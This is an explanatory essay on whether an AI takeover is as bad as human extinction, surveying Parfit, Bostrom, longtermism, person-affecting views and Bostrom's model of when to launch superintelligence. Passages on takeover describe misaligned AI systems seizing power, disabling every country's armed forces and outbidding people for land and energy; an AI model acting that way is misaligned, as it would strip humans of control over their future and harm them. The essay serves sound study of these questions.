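# Do people care about humanity's long-term future, and is an AI takeover as bad as extinction?

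## What extinction and an AI takeover would each take away

Human extinction means that every human dies, leaving no human descendants. Philosophers, and more recently psychologists and economists, have asked how bad it would be, and whether it would be far worse than a disaster that killed almost everyone but left survivors to rebuild. Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could one day take control of the world from humans. Such a world might contain no people, or people living comfortably with no say in what happens, or a thriving civilisation of machines. Whether any of these outcomes would be as bad as extinction depends on what one thinks extinction takes away.

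The usual starting point is the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Few would dispute that each outcome is worse than the one before it. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and 99% dead, or between 99% and 100% dead. He thought most people would choose the first, but he believed the second was "very much greater".

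In a world of eight billion people, going from peace to 99% dead kills 7.92 billion people, and going from 99% to 100% kills another 80 million. Parfit thought the second difference was greater, even though the first involves 99 times as many deaths. Anyone who agrees with him must be counting something besides the deaths, and the obvious candidate is everything the 80 million survivors and their descendants would have gone on to do and enjoy. Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, describes this in terms of a person's "key value": people who care most about individual deaths will find the first difference greater, and people who care most about the lost future will find the second greater. Writers on the subject say that people who give the second answer find extinction "uniquely bad".

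The inference is less clean in the other direction. A person might pick the gap between peace and 99% because the deaths weigh most with them. But they might also doubt that the survivors would ever recover, in which case the 99% war has already cost humanity its future, or they might expect that future to be too grim to be worth much. (Schubert and two colleagues cut the 99% to 80% when they put the question to the public, so that recovery would seem likely.)

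Parfit's own reason was how much time humanity could have left. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If civilisation lasted that long and its whole history were a day, the 5,000 years so far would take up less than half a second. He thought two quite different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would mourn the lost happiness. Others, who care little about that sum but a great deal about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, would mourn the achievements of later centuries, which they expect to be the highest. Parfit was writing about nuclear war, which would leave nobody to be happy or do science, so he didn't need to ask whether the happy beings or the scientists had to be human, a question that is hard to avoid with AI.

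### Three losses

It helps to split what extinction takes away into three.

One loss from extinction is the harm to people alive at the time. They die, perhaps painfully, and lose the years they would have had. The harm also includes the dread felt by those who know they are the last people.

Another loss would be the end of the languages, families, institutions and unfinished work that people hand on, and of humanity's power to decide what comes next. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes at length the philosopher Robert Adams, who described the future of humanity as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects", to which humans owe some loyalty.

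Extinction would also take away all the well-being that later beings would have enjoyed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a deliberately cautious estimate of a billion people living on Earth for a billion years. That comes to about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length, more than a million times the number of people alive today. This figure counts a life the same whenever someone lives it. Many people have some *pure time preference*, meaning that they give a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. Even a weak preference of 1% a year would shrink Bostrom's billion years of human life to the equivalent of about a billion lives today, fewer than the extinction itself would cut short.

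*What's wrong with human extinction?* (2020) sorts the losses in much the same way. It gives four possible reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would stop people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to existing people, and traumatise them. The last two are both harms to the living, and the first two correspond to the other two losses.

An asteroid that ended intelligent life would cause all three losses at once, so people thinking about asteroids don't need to separate them. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can), contrasts this with an AI takeover. It argues that if AI systems displaced humans, civilisation might continue under their control, so human life could be lost without the loss of future value.

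In an *AI takeover*, AI systems seize effectively all power against the wishes of humans, whether or not humans survive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the route most people have in mind, in which AI systems pursue goals that do not match human interests and would therefore prefer a world they fully control. For example, a group of AI systems could disable the armed forces of every country and then run the planet for its own purposes.

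*Disempowerment* means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their collective future. An AI takeover could cause it, but so could a much slower process. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, and that this need would fade as AI replaced human labour and judgement. In the paper's "relative" form of disempowerment, people live well on investments or a basic income while AI systems make more and more of the important decisions. In the "absolute" form, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also holds that humanity could survive and even prosper while permanently disempowered, and it warns against equating disempowerment with extinction.

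The table sets some of these outcomes against the three losses.

| Outcome | Harm to people now alive | End of humanity's story or control | Loss of future well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid ends intelligent life | Everyone dies | Both end | All of it |
| War kills 99%, survivors rebuild | Almost everyone dies | Neither ends | Little, mostly delay |
| AI takeover kills everyone; the AI systems have no experiences | Everyone dies | Both end | All of it |
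| AI takeover kills everyone; the AI systems have good lives | Everyone dies | Both end | Perhaps none |
| AI takeover leaves people comfortable; the AI systems have no experiences | Little | Control ends | Possibly most of it |
| AI takeover leaves people comfortable; the AI systems have good lives | Little | Control ends | Perhaps none |

Every kind of AI takeover ends human control, by definition. The other two losses vary between takeovers, and both are uncertain. Researchers disagree about how many people a takeover would kill, and nobody knows whether advanced AI systems would have experiences or whether those experiences would be good. The outcome in the last column could also be worse than a total loss, because a takeover that filled the future with suffering would leave less well-being, on balance, than an empty planet.

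### Existential catastrophe

Much of the discussion of AI risk uses the term *existential risk*, which is broader than extinction. Bostrom defines it as a risk that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Either outcome would be an *existential catastrophe*. For example, if civilisation collapsed and a few million farmers lived on without ever rebuilding it, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction.

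Bostrom sorts the possibilities into four classes. Humanity might die out early. It might survive but stagnate, never coming near the limits of what technology allows. It might reach those limits in a way that is badly and permanently flawed. Or it might reach them without such flaws but ruin its prospects afterwards.

Two details of this scheme matter for AI. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its species, because he sees no reason to think that the biological species tracks what is worth valuing. An AI system that killed every human being would itself be intelligent and would have originated on Earth. Read literally, then, the definition does not settle whether "humanity" has gone extinct, although by the plain meaning of extinction it certainly has. (*'Humanity'*, a paper on the ethics of extinction, remarks that philosophers use the word in many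 ways without clear agreement.)

Calling a future flawed or ruined requires a value judgement, as Bostrom acknowledges, whereas early extinction and stagnation can be described without one. In his example of a flawed future, machines replace biological minds but lack consciousness, leaving a world of great wealth with arguably no one to enjoy it. If the machines were conscious and happy, it would be much less obvious that an existential catastrophe had occurred. Kulveit and colleagues regard permanent disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards hold up, because people could no longer direct resources to goals they chose. That is a judgement about the worth of human control, and someone who cares only about well-being could reject it. So labelling an AI takeover an existential catastrophe does not show that it is as bad as extinction, because using the label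 often assumes an answer to that question.

### How much each loss counts

People can agree about what an outcome would take away but disagree about how much the loss matters. Four terms describe most of these disagreements.

*Scope sensitivity* means valuing an outcome more as the number of lives or the amount of good at stake rises. For example, a scope-sensitive person would give more to save 2,000 people than to save 20. Scope sensitivity matters a great deal here because the argument for caring about lost future well-being depends heavily on how much would be lost.

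*Welfarism* is the view that how good an outcome is depends only on the well-being of the individuals in it. If a language dies out and nobody's life, now or later, goes worse as a result, a welfarist sees no loss. A welfarist can likewise regret the end of human control only for its effect on someone's well-being.

Welfarists disagree about how to count people who do not yet exist. On the *total view*, an outcome is better if it contains more total well-being, including that of people whose existence depends on our choices. So ten billion people with good lives are better than five billion with equally good lives. On a *person-affecting view*, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, and failing to create a happy person is no loss. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, gives the example of a couple deciding whether to have a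 third child. On this view, other things equal, a world without the child is exactly as good as a world with it.

These two views differ greatly on how much is lost when the death toll in Parfit's wars rises from 99% to 100%. On a person-affecting view, the loss is 80 million lives, since the generations who never come to exist are not victims. On the total view, it is those 80 million and perhaps 10<sup>16</sup> more. The same disagreement appears in recent work on AI policy. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, observes that the risk of individual death stands out if one considers only the interests of existing people, while existential risk becomes a central concern once one includes every generation that might come to exist.

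### Three questions that people run together

"Do people care about the long-term future?" can be a question about what people actually value. Both surveys and behaviour provide evidence about this. For instance, economists use what people pay for small reductions in risk to estimate the *value of a statistical life*, the sum a society will pay to prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they have together paid $10 million to prevent one expected death.

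It can also be a question about what people would value on reflection, after learning the facts, hearing the arguments and noticing where their own opinions conflict. Bostrom suggests that most of the world's population would come to favour reducing existential risk after reasonable deliberation. That is a plausible guess, but much harder to test than a claim about present opinion.

The question can also be about what is in fact valuable, whatever anyone thinks. Parfit moved from what people actually value to what is valuable within two sentences. His remark about what most people believe was a claim about psychology, which *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) later tested. His remark about the true size of the gap was a claim about ethics, and no survey could refute it, just as polls in a slave-owning society could not have settled whether slavery was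 wrong. Likewise, a good argument for the total view would not show that voters accept it, or that a government may act on it without asking them. Moral sceptics, who deny that any moral theory could be true, will think the only real questions are about actual and considered values.

### Four positions

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, another essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts the moral debate about AI into three standpoints: total utilitarianism, a wish to preserve the human species, and concern for the people who exist now. Total utilitarians can disagree about what an AI civilisation would be worth, so splitting them into two groups gives four positions. A person can lean towards more than one.

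Some people hold that future generations outweigh the present one. They usually accept *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important moral considerations today, and they consider a takeover about as bad as extinction if it prevents most future well-being. Others put the people alive now first, so they think extinction and takeover are bad mainly because of what they would do to those people, who also stand to gain from AI if it goes well. A third group values humanity's continuation in its own right and would count human extinction, or the end of human self-government, as a grave loss even if nobody suffered and happy machines replaced us. A fourth group thinks the future need not be human to be good. In their view, a takeover that killed people would be terrible for those people, but most of what made the future worth having could survive if the AI systems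 went on to flourish.

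## The view that future generations outweigh the present one

Anyone who accepts the total view can agree with Parfit that going from 99% dead to 100% dead is the greater difference, because the survivors' descendants count too. Parfit wrote that classical utilitarians would side with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought the destruction of mankind would be "by far the greatest of all conceivable crimes". On this view, a person alive today counts as much as a person born in the year 50,000, but the people of later millennia would far outnumber us.

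### Counting the lives

Suppose a policy would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. Multiplying that reduction by Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives gives ten billion lives saved in expectation (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability), more than the number of people now alive. Bostrom's own example is a reduction a hundred times smaller, one millionth of one percentage point, which would save a hundred million lives in expectation.

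His less cautious estimates of the potential are 10<sup>34</sup> years of biological human life if people settle the reachable universe, and 10<sup>54</sup> years of experience if most future minds run on computers. The argument needs only the more cautious figure of 10<sup>16</sup>, which is already enough to outweigh almost anything one could do for the present generation.

The figure of 10<sup>16</sup>, however, applies only if humanity lasts the full billion years, and surviving one danger doesn't guarantee surviving the next. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it could expect to last only about five centuries. With ten billion people living in each, that makes 50 billion future lives, and a one-in-a-million cut in this century's risk would save about 50,000 of them in expectation. An estimate close to ten billion lives saved depends on believing that the risk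 will fall to almost nothing after a dangerous period. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, trace this idea of a "time of perils" to the astronomer Carl Sagan and note that it is controversial. But a sceptic would have to be very confident that the idea is wrong to escape the argument, because even a 1% chance that humanity gets through and then lasts a billion years leaves 10<sup>14</sup> expected lives, and the same small cut in risk would then save a hundred million in expectation.

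### Why safety outweighs speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the thought that large numbers of future lives might seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and that ten billion people could live around each. Humanity would then lose 10<sup>23</sup> lives for every century it delayed settling the supercluster, or more than ten trillion a second. If the people were computer simulations, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> a second. This loss is the *astronomical waste* of the title, although according to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry, writers now mostly use the phrase for what we would lose if humanity never expanded.

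Bostrom nevertheless concluded that utilitarians should care about safety far more than speed, because extinction would eliminate the whole of a very long future and delay only a few years of it. If a settled civilisation could last *T* years, a delay of *d* years loses about *d*/*T* of its value, and lowering the risk of extinction by *p* saves about *p* of its value. The delay is worth accepting whenever *p* is greater than *d*/*T*. Galaxies last for billions of years, so taking *T* as one billion, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. A one-year delay would be worth accepting if it lowered the risk by more than one in a billion.

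On the total view, we should pick whichever course is safer and let speed decide only when the risks are practically equal. This does not always favour delay. If pausing some technology made a civilisation-ending war more likely by two in a billion, and did nothing else for safety, the pause would fail the same test. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom turned this reasoning into a rule of thumb he called *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He added that the rule is not absolute, because people have other moral ends.

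### Strong longtermism

A large future matters to our decisions only if we can affect it. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that we can. *Strong longtermism* is the view that nothing about what we do now matters more than how it affects the far future, which they define as everything after roughly the next hundred years. Their claim covers the most important decisions, such as how a society or a donor spends money that isn't restricted to a particular cause, and which career a person chooses. They argue that the best options in those decisions do far more good in the far future than in the near future.

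Their benchmark for near-term good is handing out insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with ways of reducing catastrophic risk, using three estimates of how many people will live in the future. The main estimate, 10<sup>24</sup>, gives some weight to space settlement and conscious AI. The lowest, 10<sup>14</sup>, excludes both and assumes humanity lasts a million years on Earth.

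| What $100 buys | Lives, if 10<sup>24</sup> to come | Lives, if 10<sup>18</sup> to come | Lives, if 10<sup>14</sup> to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the lowest estimate, asteroid detection is much less cost-effective than bednets, and pandemic preparation is slightly less so. Only AI safety is still more cost-effective, and it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill say there are no hard data on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They assume that the chance this century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction is 0.1% or more, and that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. They regard both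 figures as very conservative, and many people would agree. But for a reader who won't count space settlement or digital minds, the case depends on a judgement about AI, and partly on whether an AI takeover would be as bad as extinction.

The figures also apply to the next $100 spent at the time of writing. According to the paper, only one major foundation then had AI risk as a key focus, and it was spending under $30 million a year.

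### What welfarism leaves open

None of this follows from welfarism alone, which doesn't specify how to combine the well-being of different people. Different ways of combining it lead to very different conclusions about extinction.

They are easier to compare in a case where extinction harms no one alive. Suppose everyone became infertile, nobody minded, and everyone alive lived a full and contented life before humanity ended. In the formulas below, *w* is a person's lifetime well-being, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and Σ is the sum over everyone who ever lives.

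| View | Value of the world | Would this painless ending be bad? |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Σ *w* | Yes, if future lives would be good on balance |
| Average | (Σ *w*) / *N*, where *N* is the number of people who ever live | Only if future lives would be better than the average so far |
| Critical-level | Σ (*w* − *c*), where *c* is a fixed level above zero | Only if future lives would average more than *c* |
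| Time-discounted total | Σ (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> *w*, where *r* is the yearly discount and *t* is how many years away the life is | Yes, if the lives of the next few centuries would be good |

If humanity ended by killing everyone painlessly, each formula would also register the years that the living lost.

Suppose that lives so far have averaged 50 on some scale, and that future lives would average 40 and all be well worth living. On the average view, it would be better if none of those future people ever lived. If future lives would average 60, ending humanity would be a loss, but the overall average would be almost exactly 60 whether there were 10<sup>14</sup> future people or 10<sup>16</sup>, so past a certain point the size of the future barely matters.

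On the critical-level view, population size matters as much as it does on the total view, but adding people can make the world better or worse. If *c* is 20, a life at 30 adds 10 and a life at 15 subtracts 5. So 10<sup>16</sup> people with lives at 15 would make the world enormously worse, though each of them would be glad to be alive. Most people will find that hard to believe. But the total view also has an awkward implication, which Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than billions of people with wonderful lives. Philosophers proposed critical levels largely to avoid this conclusion.

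On the total view, the argument that future generations outweigh the present one also depends on future lives being good on balance. If the average future life were bad for the person living it, painless human extinction would be an improvement.

In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead lists four questions on which the priority of existential risk depends: whether it matters that people exist in the future, whether each further period of flourishing adds less than the one before, whether we should discount future benefits, and whether we should maximise expected value in one-off gambles with high stakes and low probabilities. He answers yes to the first and last questions and no to the other two. A welfarist could give the opposite answer to any of them.

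Greaves and MacAskill accept that extinction may be no great loss on some theories of population, which is partly why they turn to AI. They think a world run by AI systems would probably have a very large population, perhaps mostly of AI systems. Someone who sees no value in adding happy people can still care how well those lives would go, provided AI systems can have good or bad lives.

### Discounting for time alone

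Pure time preference weakens the argument more than any other change to the total view. If a life counts for 1% less with each year that it lies in the future, about 23,000 people living 1,000 years from now would count as much as one person alive today. If all 10<sup>16</sup> of Bostrom's future people lived 3,700 years from now, they would together count for less than one person alive today.

Greaves and MacAskill call a zero rate of pure time preference "near-essential" to their case. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom thought the argument could survive some discounting, but it can do so only if the discount rate is minute or falls towards zero. Even light would take millions of years to cross the supercluster, which he thought could hold 10<sup>38</sup> simulated lives a century. At a discount rate of 1% a year, that many lives 9,000 years from now would count for less than one life today.

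Pure time preference gives a life less weight just because it comes later, which is hard to defend as an ethical principle. Economists have other, good reasons to discount money and goods. Later generations will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them, and they might never exist. But those reasons concern how much good we'd do or how likely we are to do it, not the date itself. With a pure time preference of 1% a year, a contemporary of Alexander the Great would have been right to give the eight billion people alive today, combined, less weight than one neighbour. According to Greaves and MacAskill, almost all moral philosophers reject pure time preference. Economists are more divided. In a survey they cite of economists with expertise in discounting, 38% agreed with a zero rate.

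Favouring one's own contemporaries is easier to defend, much as parents may favour their own children. But on the 10<sup>16</sup> estimate, there would be more than a million future people for every person now alive, so this partiality would change the result only if each living person counted for over a million times as much as a future one.

### Whether the living become a rounding error

The most common complaint about the view also concerns that ratio. If 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake, the eight billion people alive today make up less than one part in a million of the total. Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, objects in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) to deciding whether to delay AI by "inserting astronomically large numbers into one side of the equation". He says he would accept a one-year delay that cut the chance of human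 extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved would die in that time.

On the total view, if AI-caused extinction would end the future, refusing the ten-year delay is a huge mistake. Reducing the risk of losing 10<sup>16</sup> lives by one percentage point saves 10<sup>14</sup> lives in expectation, a hundred thousand times the billion lives that Barnett is worried about. Barnett separately doubts, for reasons discussed later, that an AI takeover would prevent those future lives. But even someone who was sure it would might balk at letting a billion people die to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

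A defender of the total view can answer that it doesn't discount the living. A rescue worker who saves a hundred strangers instead of one hasn't treated the one as worthless, and the same is true with larger numbers. Reducing the risk of extinction also protects people alive now. That last point doesn't apply to Barnett's example, where the interests of present and future people conflict.

Another answer is that few people hold only the total view. Bostrom's often-quoted line that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" begins "For standard utilitarians". *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* objects that critics drop this qualifier, and adds that Bostrom isn't a consequentialist (someone who judges acts only by their results). This answers the charge against Bostrom but not against the total view.

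### Tiny probabilities and distant effects

Some people accept that future lives matter but distrust multiplying the number of lives by a tiny probability of saving them. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly fail, and the thousand people will die. Philosophers call a willingness to take such gambles *fanaticism*.

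Avoiding fanaticism is harder than it looks. Suppose someone can swap a guaranteed benefit for a prize that is vastly larger but 0.1% less likely. That seems a good trade, and so does each further swap on the same terms. But after about 28,000 swaps, the chance of winning anything is one in a trillion. The only way to avoid this is to refuse a swap at some point, however large the new prize is, which also seems unreasonable.

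Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that the probabilities are small enough for fanaticism to be a concern. People wear helmets to guard against risks of around one in a million, and Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. The argument is stronger for governments than for individuals, since on the same estimate a $10,000 donation would lower the risk by only one in ten billion. They list fanaticism among the weakest points of their case.

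Barnett's main objection is that we can't predict effects so far ahead. He points out that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty years, and that almost nobody would accept a ruinous war for the sake of benefits over the next billion years. Greaves and MacAskill agree that far-future effects are usually harder to foresee, and that in some decisions the expected effects fade with time until the near-term ones matter more. They deny that this is true of how a society spends its resources, because some conditions tend to last once reached. Extinction is the clearest example, because if everyone dies this century, there will be no humans in the year 50,000, whatever else happens.

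That seems right for an asteroid, but it is less clear what an AI policy would change permanently. Barnett argues that a delay might only postpone an inevitable transition to an AI-run world, and so have no lasting effect. A supporter of delay has to show that the extra time would permanently improve the odds, for instance because researchers would use it to make the systems safer.

### Giving the future large but limited weight

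One can think the long-term future matters a great deal without letting it decide everything. Greaves and Tarsney argue that the usual case for longtermism supports only a "minimal" version, on which a few key decision-makers should put much more into reducing risks from technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. The case is about the value of the next dollar, which may fall quickly once the best projects are funded. It would still hold, they say, if spending 2% of world GDP used up every opportunity better than helping people now. They don't claim that 2% would be enough to do this, and with enough future lives at stake, even very poor returns could justify spending more.

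Others question how much people are obliged to do for future generations. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are high enough, and no serious moral constraint applies, people ought to choose something close to the best option. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, argues that there are strong grounds for rejecting this kind of principle. The philosopher Karri Heikkinen raises a related problem about adding up small claims. Many people think that no number of mild headaches could outweigh one person's death. A donation to reduce extinction risk gives each possible future person only a minute chance of benefiting, while a bednet gives a particular child real protection, so someone who refuses to add up small claims may favour the child. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same reasoning would excuse people from voting or cutting their carbon emissions.

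A person unsure which moral theory is right could also divide influence among the theories in a "moral parliament". Defending his 2026 paper on AI timing, Bostrom said his earlier work had mostly explored what follows from an impersonal perspective, and suggested treating the interests of existing people as one caucus in such a parliament. Someone 30% confident in the total view might give it 30% of the seats. Its delegates would use their influence to prevent extinction, but the prospect of 10<sup>16</sup> lives wouldn't gain them more seats. If the same person instead multiplied each theory's stakes by their confidence in it, the total view would usually decide the outcome even at 1% confidence.

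## The view that the people alive now come first

Someone who rejects the total view can explain why the prospect of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives does not move them. The philosopher Jan Narveson set out the alternative in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) and *Moral Problems of Population* (1973). He wrote that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Narveson thought morality concerned how we treat people, and if a person is never conceived, there is no one to treat well or badly.

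Suppose a hospital can either save a five-year-old's life or pay for fertility treatment that would give a couple a baby, who would have as many good years as the five-year-old has left. Ignoring the effects on everyone else, the two options are equally good on the total view. Most people would save the five-year-old without hesitation. A person-affecting view explains why, since the five-year-old would lose decades of life by dying, whereas nobody loses anything by never being conceived.

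The same reasoning applies to the end of humanity. If it came about through painless infertility that nobody minded, a person-affecting view would give us nothing to regret. (In reality most people would mind a great deal, which is a separate objection.)

### Happy lives and miserable lives

If a couple knew that any child they conceived would live for two years in agony, almost everyone would say they had a strong reason not to conceive. Yet few people think that a couple who could have a happy child ought to have one for the child's sake. The philosopher Jeff McMahan named this pair of judgements the Asymmetry. Narveson explained it by saying that parents who create a suffering child wrong that child, but a couple who stay childless don't wrong anyone.

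The Asymmetry has the awkward implication that painless extinction could be better than a mostly happy future. Suppose 10<sup>16</sup> people will live if humanity survives, and one in a hundred of them will have a life so bad that it would have been better never to start it. If misery counts against a future and happiness counts for nothing, survival means 10<sup>14</sup> terrible lives with no benefit to outweigh them. Extinction would then be better, even though 99% of the people it prevented would have been glad to be alive. A defender can reply that happy lives offset miserable ones but add no value beyond that, which makes a mostly happy future neutral instead of bad. But this is hard to reconcile with Narveson's explanation, since other people's happiness does nothing for the child in agony.

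In *Weighing Lives* (2004), John Broome points out a logical problem with neutrality. A couple might have three options: have no child, have a child whose lifetime well-being is 60, or have the same child and give it a medicine that raises its well-being to 80. If having no child is exactly as good as having the child with the medicine, and exactly as good as having the child without it, then the last two options must be equally good. They aren't, because the child is better off with the medicine.

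The usual response is that having the child is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as having no child, much as a career in law might be neither better nor worse than a career in music. Broome called this kind of neutrality "greedy". If adding a happy person makes two outcomes hard to rank, then adding a happy person while slightly harming someone alive may make them hard to rank too. The harm would then no longer make the outcome worse, even though a person-affecting view was supposed to protect existing people from having harms to them offset in this way.

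### Our choices change who will exist

The hardest problem for person-affecting views is that our choices affect who is born. If our parents had conceived a month later, from a different egg and sperm, they would have had a different child. Parfit asked how many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways or cars. Any large policy changes whom people meet and when they have children, so after a century or two there may be no one alive who would have existed without it.

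In one of Parfit's examples, a community decides to use up its natural resources. People live slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. The people in the impoverished world have lives worth living, and they would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources. The policy is therefore worse for nobody, yet almost everyone thinks it is wrong. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*.

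The problem bears on whose interests a person-affecting view should include. If someone buries a landmine that will maim a child in ten years, it seems absurd to ignore the child just because she hasn't been conceived yet. So most people who like the view would count not only people alive today but also anyone who will exist whatever we choose. That would include the child if burying the mine made no difference to who was born.

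For decisions about advanced AI, these two versions apply to almost the same people. Very capable AI would change people's work, travel and family plans almost everywhere, so within a few years nearly every baby born would be a different person from the one who would have been born without it. Only people conceived before the decision took effect would exist either way, and most of them are alive today.

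In a 2012 paper, Christopher Meacham proposed softening the non-identity problem by matching the people in one possible future with counterparts in another, so that someone born into the impoverished world can complain that their counterpart would have been better off. This gives the right answer about using up resources, but it doesn't make extinction any worse, because if humanity dies out, no later person exists to complain.

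### A gamble on a much longer life

A person-affecting view can favour taking large risks with AI, because nearly everyone alive today will die within a century anyway. Bostrom works through this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He hopes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field, could cure disease and ageing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book about the danger of superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally maintain "that if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a risky operation.

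His simplest model has two options, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live about 1,400 years on average.

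If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The life to be gained is 35 times as long as the life at risk, so any chance of success above one in 35 raises the average length of life.

The general version uses yearly death rates and the quality of life. Someone who faces a constant yearly risk of dying *m* lives 1/*m* years on average. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> be the death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> the quality of a year of life before and after. Then launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × *q*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub> is greater than *q*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub>, which gives

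*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*q*<sub>1</sub> *m*<sub>0</sub>).

If life afterwards were also twice as good, the limit would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. But if medical gains added only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60 with no change in quality, launching would lower life expectancy at any risk above 33%.

These formulas use the risk that AI kills everyone, which is different from the risk of an AI takeover. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave people alive, so the tolerable chance of building one could be even higher, "plausibly as high as 100%" on these assumptions. Suppose a takeover were certain but had a 10% chance of sparing everyone and giving them the new medicine. The risk of death would be 90%, below the limit of 97%. On this view, losing human control matters only if it makes the survivors' lives worse, so a takeover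 may be far less bad than extinction, depending on how many people it kills and how well the survivors live.

The 97% figure applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching, and it assumes that an extra year is worth as much to someone with centuries ahead as to someone with months. It is the level of risk at which launching stops raising average life expectancy, and a risk can raise the average without being acceptable. Asked about the person-affecting stance behind this analysis, Bostrom replied that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance" or the one he would endorse overall.

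### How long to wait

A more realistic question is when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before launch, and safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by the same fraction each year.

Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of success by five percentage points. It also costs each person 2.5% of their 50% chance of benefiting, which is 1.25 points, so the wait is worthwhile. Once the risk is down to 10%, another year would gain only one point and cost 2.25, so it would be better to have launched already. The exact rule is to launch when the risk falls to

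(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*),

where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*) and *g* is the fraction by which the risk falls each year. If the risk falls by 10% a year, this comes to about 19%, and getting there from 50% takes 9.4 years.

These results mostly don't depend on the figure of 1,400 years. If people could live for a million years after a successful launch, the launch point would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because when the gain is already enormous, what matters is the chance of living long enough to benefit. But if success added only 20 years of life, the launch point would drop to about 6%, and the best wait starting from a 50% risk would roughly double, to almost 20 years.

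Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in stages. The table gives the best wait in three cases, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| Years count for 3% less with each year of delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
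| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
| Extra years are worth less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Pure time preference lengthens the waits in the second row because most of the benefit lies centuries away, while the danger of dying at launch is immediate. On the total view, by contrast, it makes extinction matter less. Time preference can also favour an earlier launch in Bostrom's model if life afterwards would be much better, because an impatient person wants that life to start sooner.

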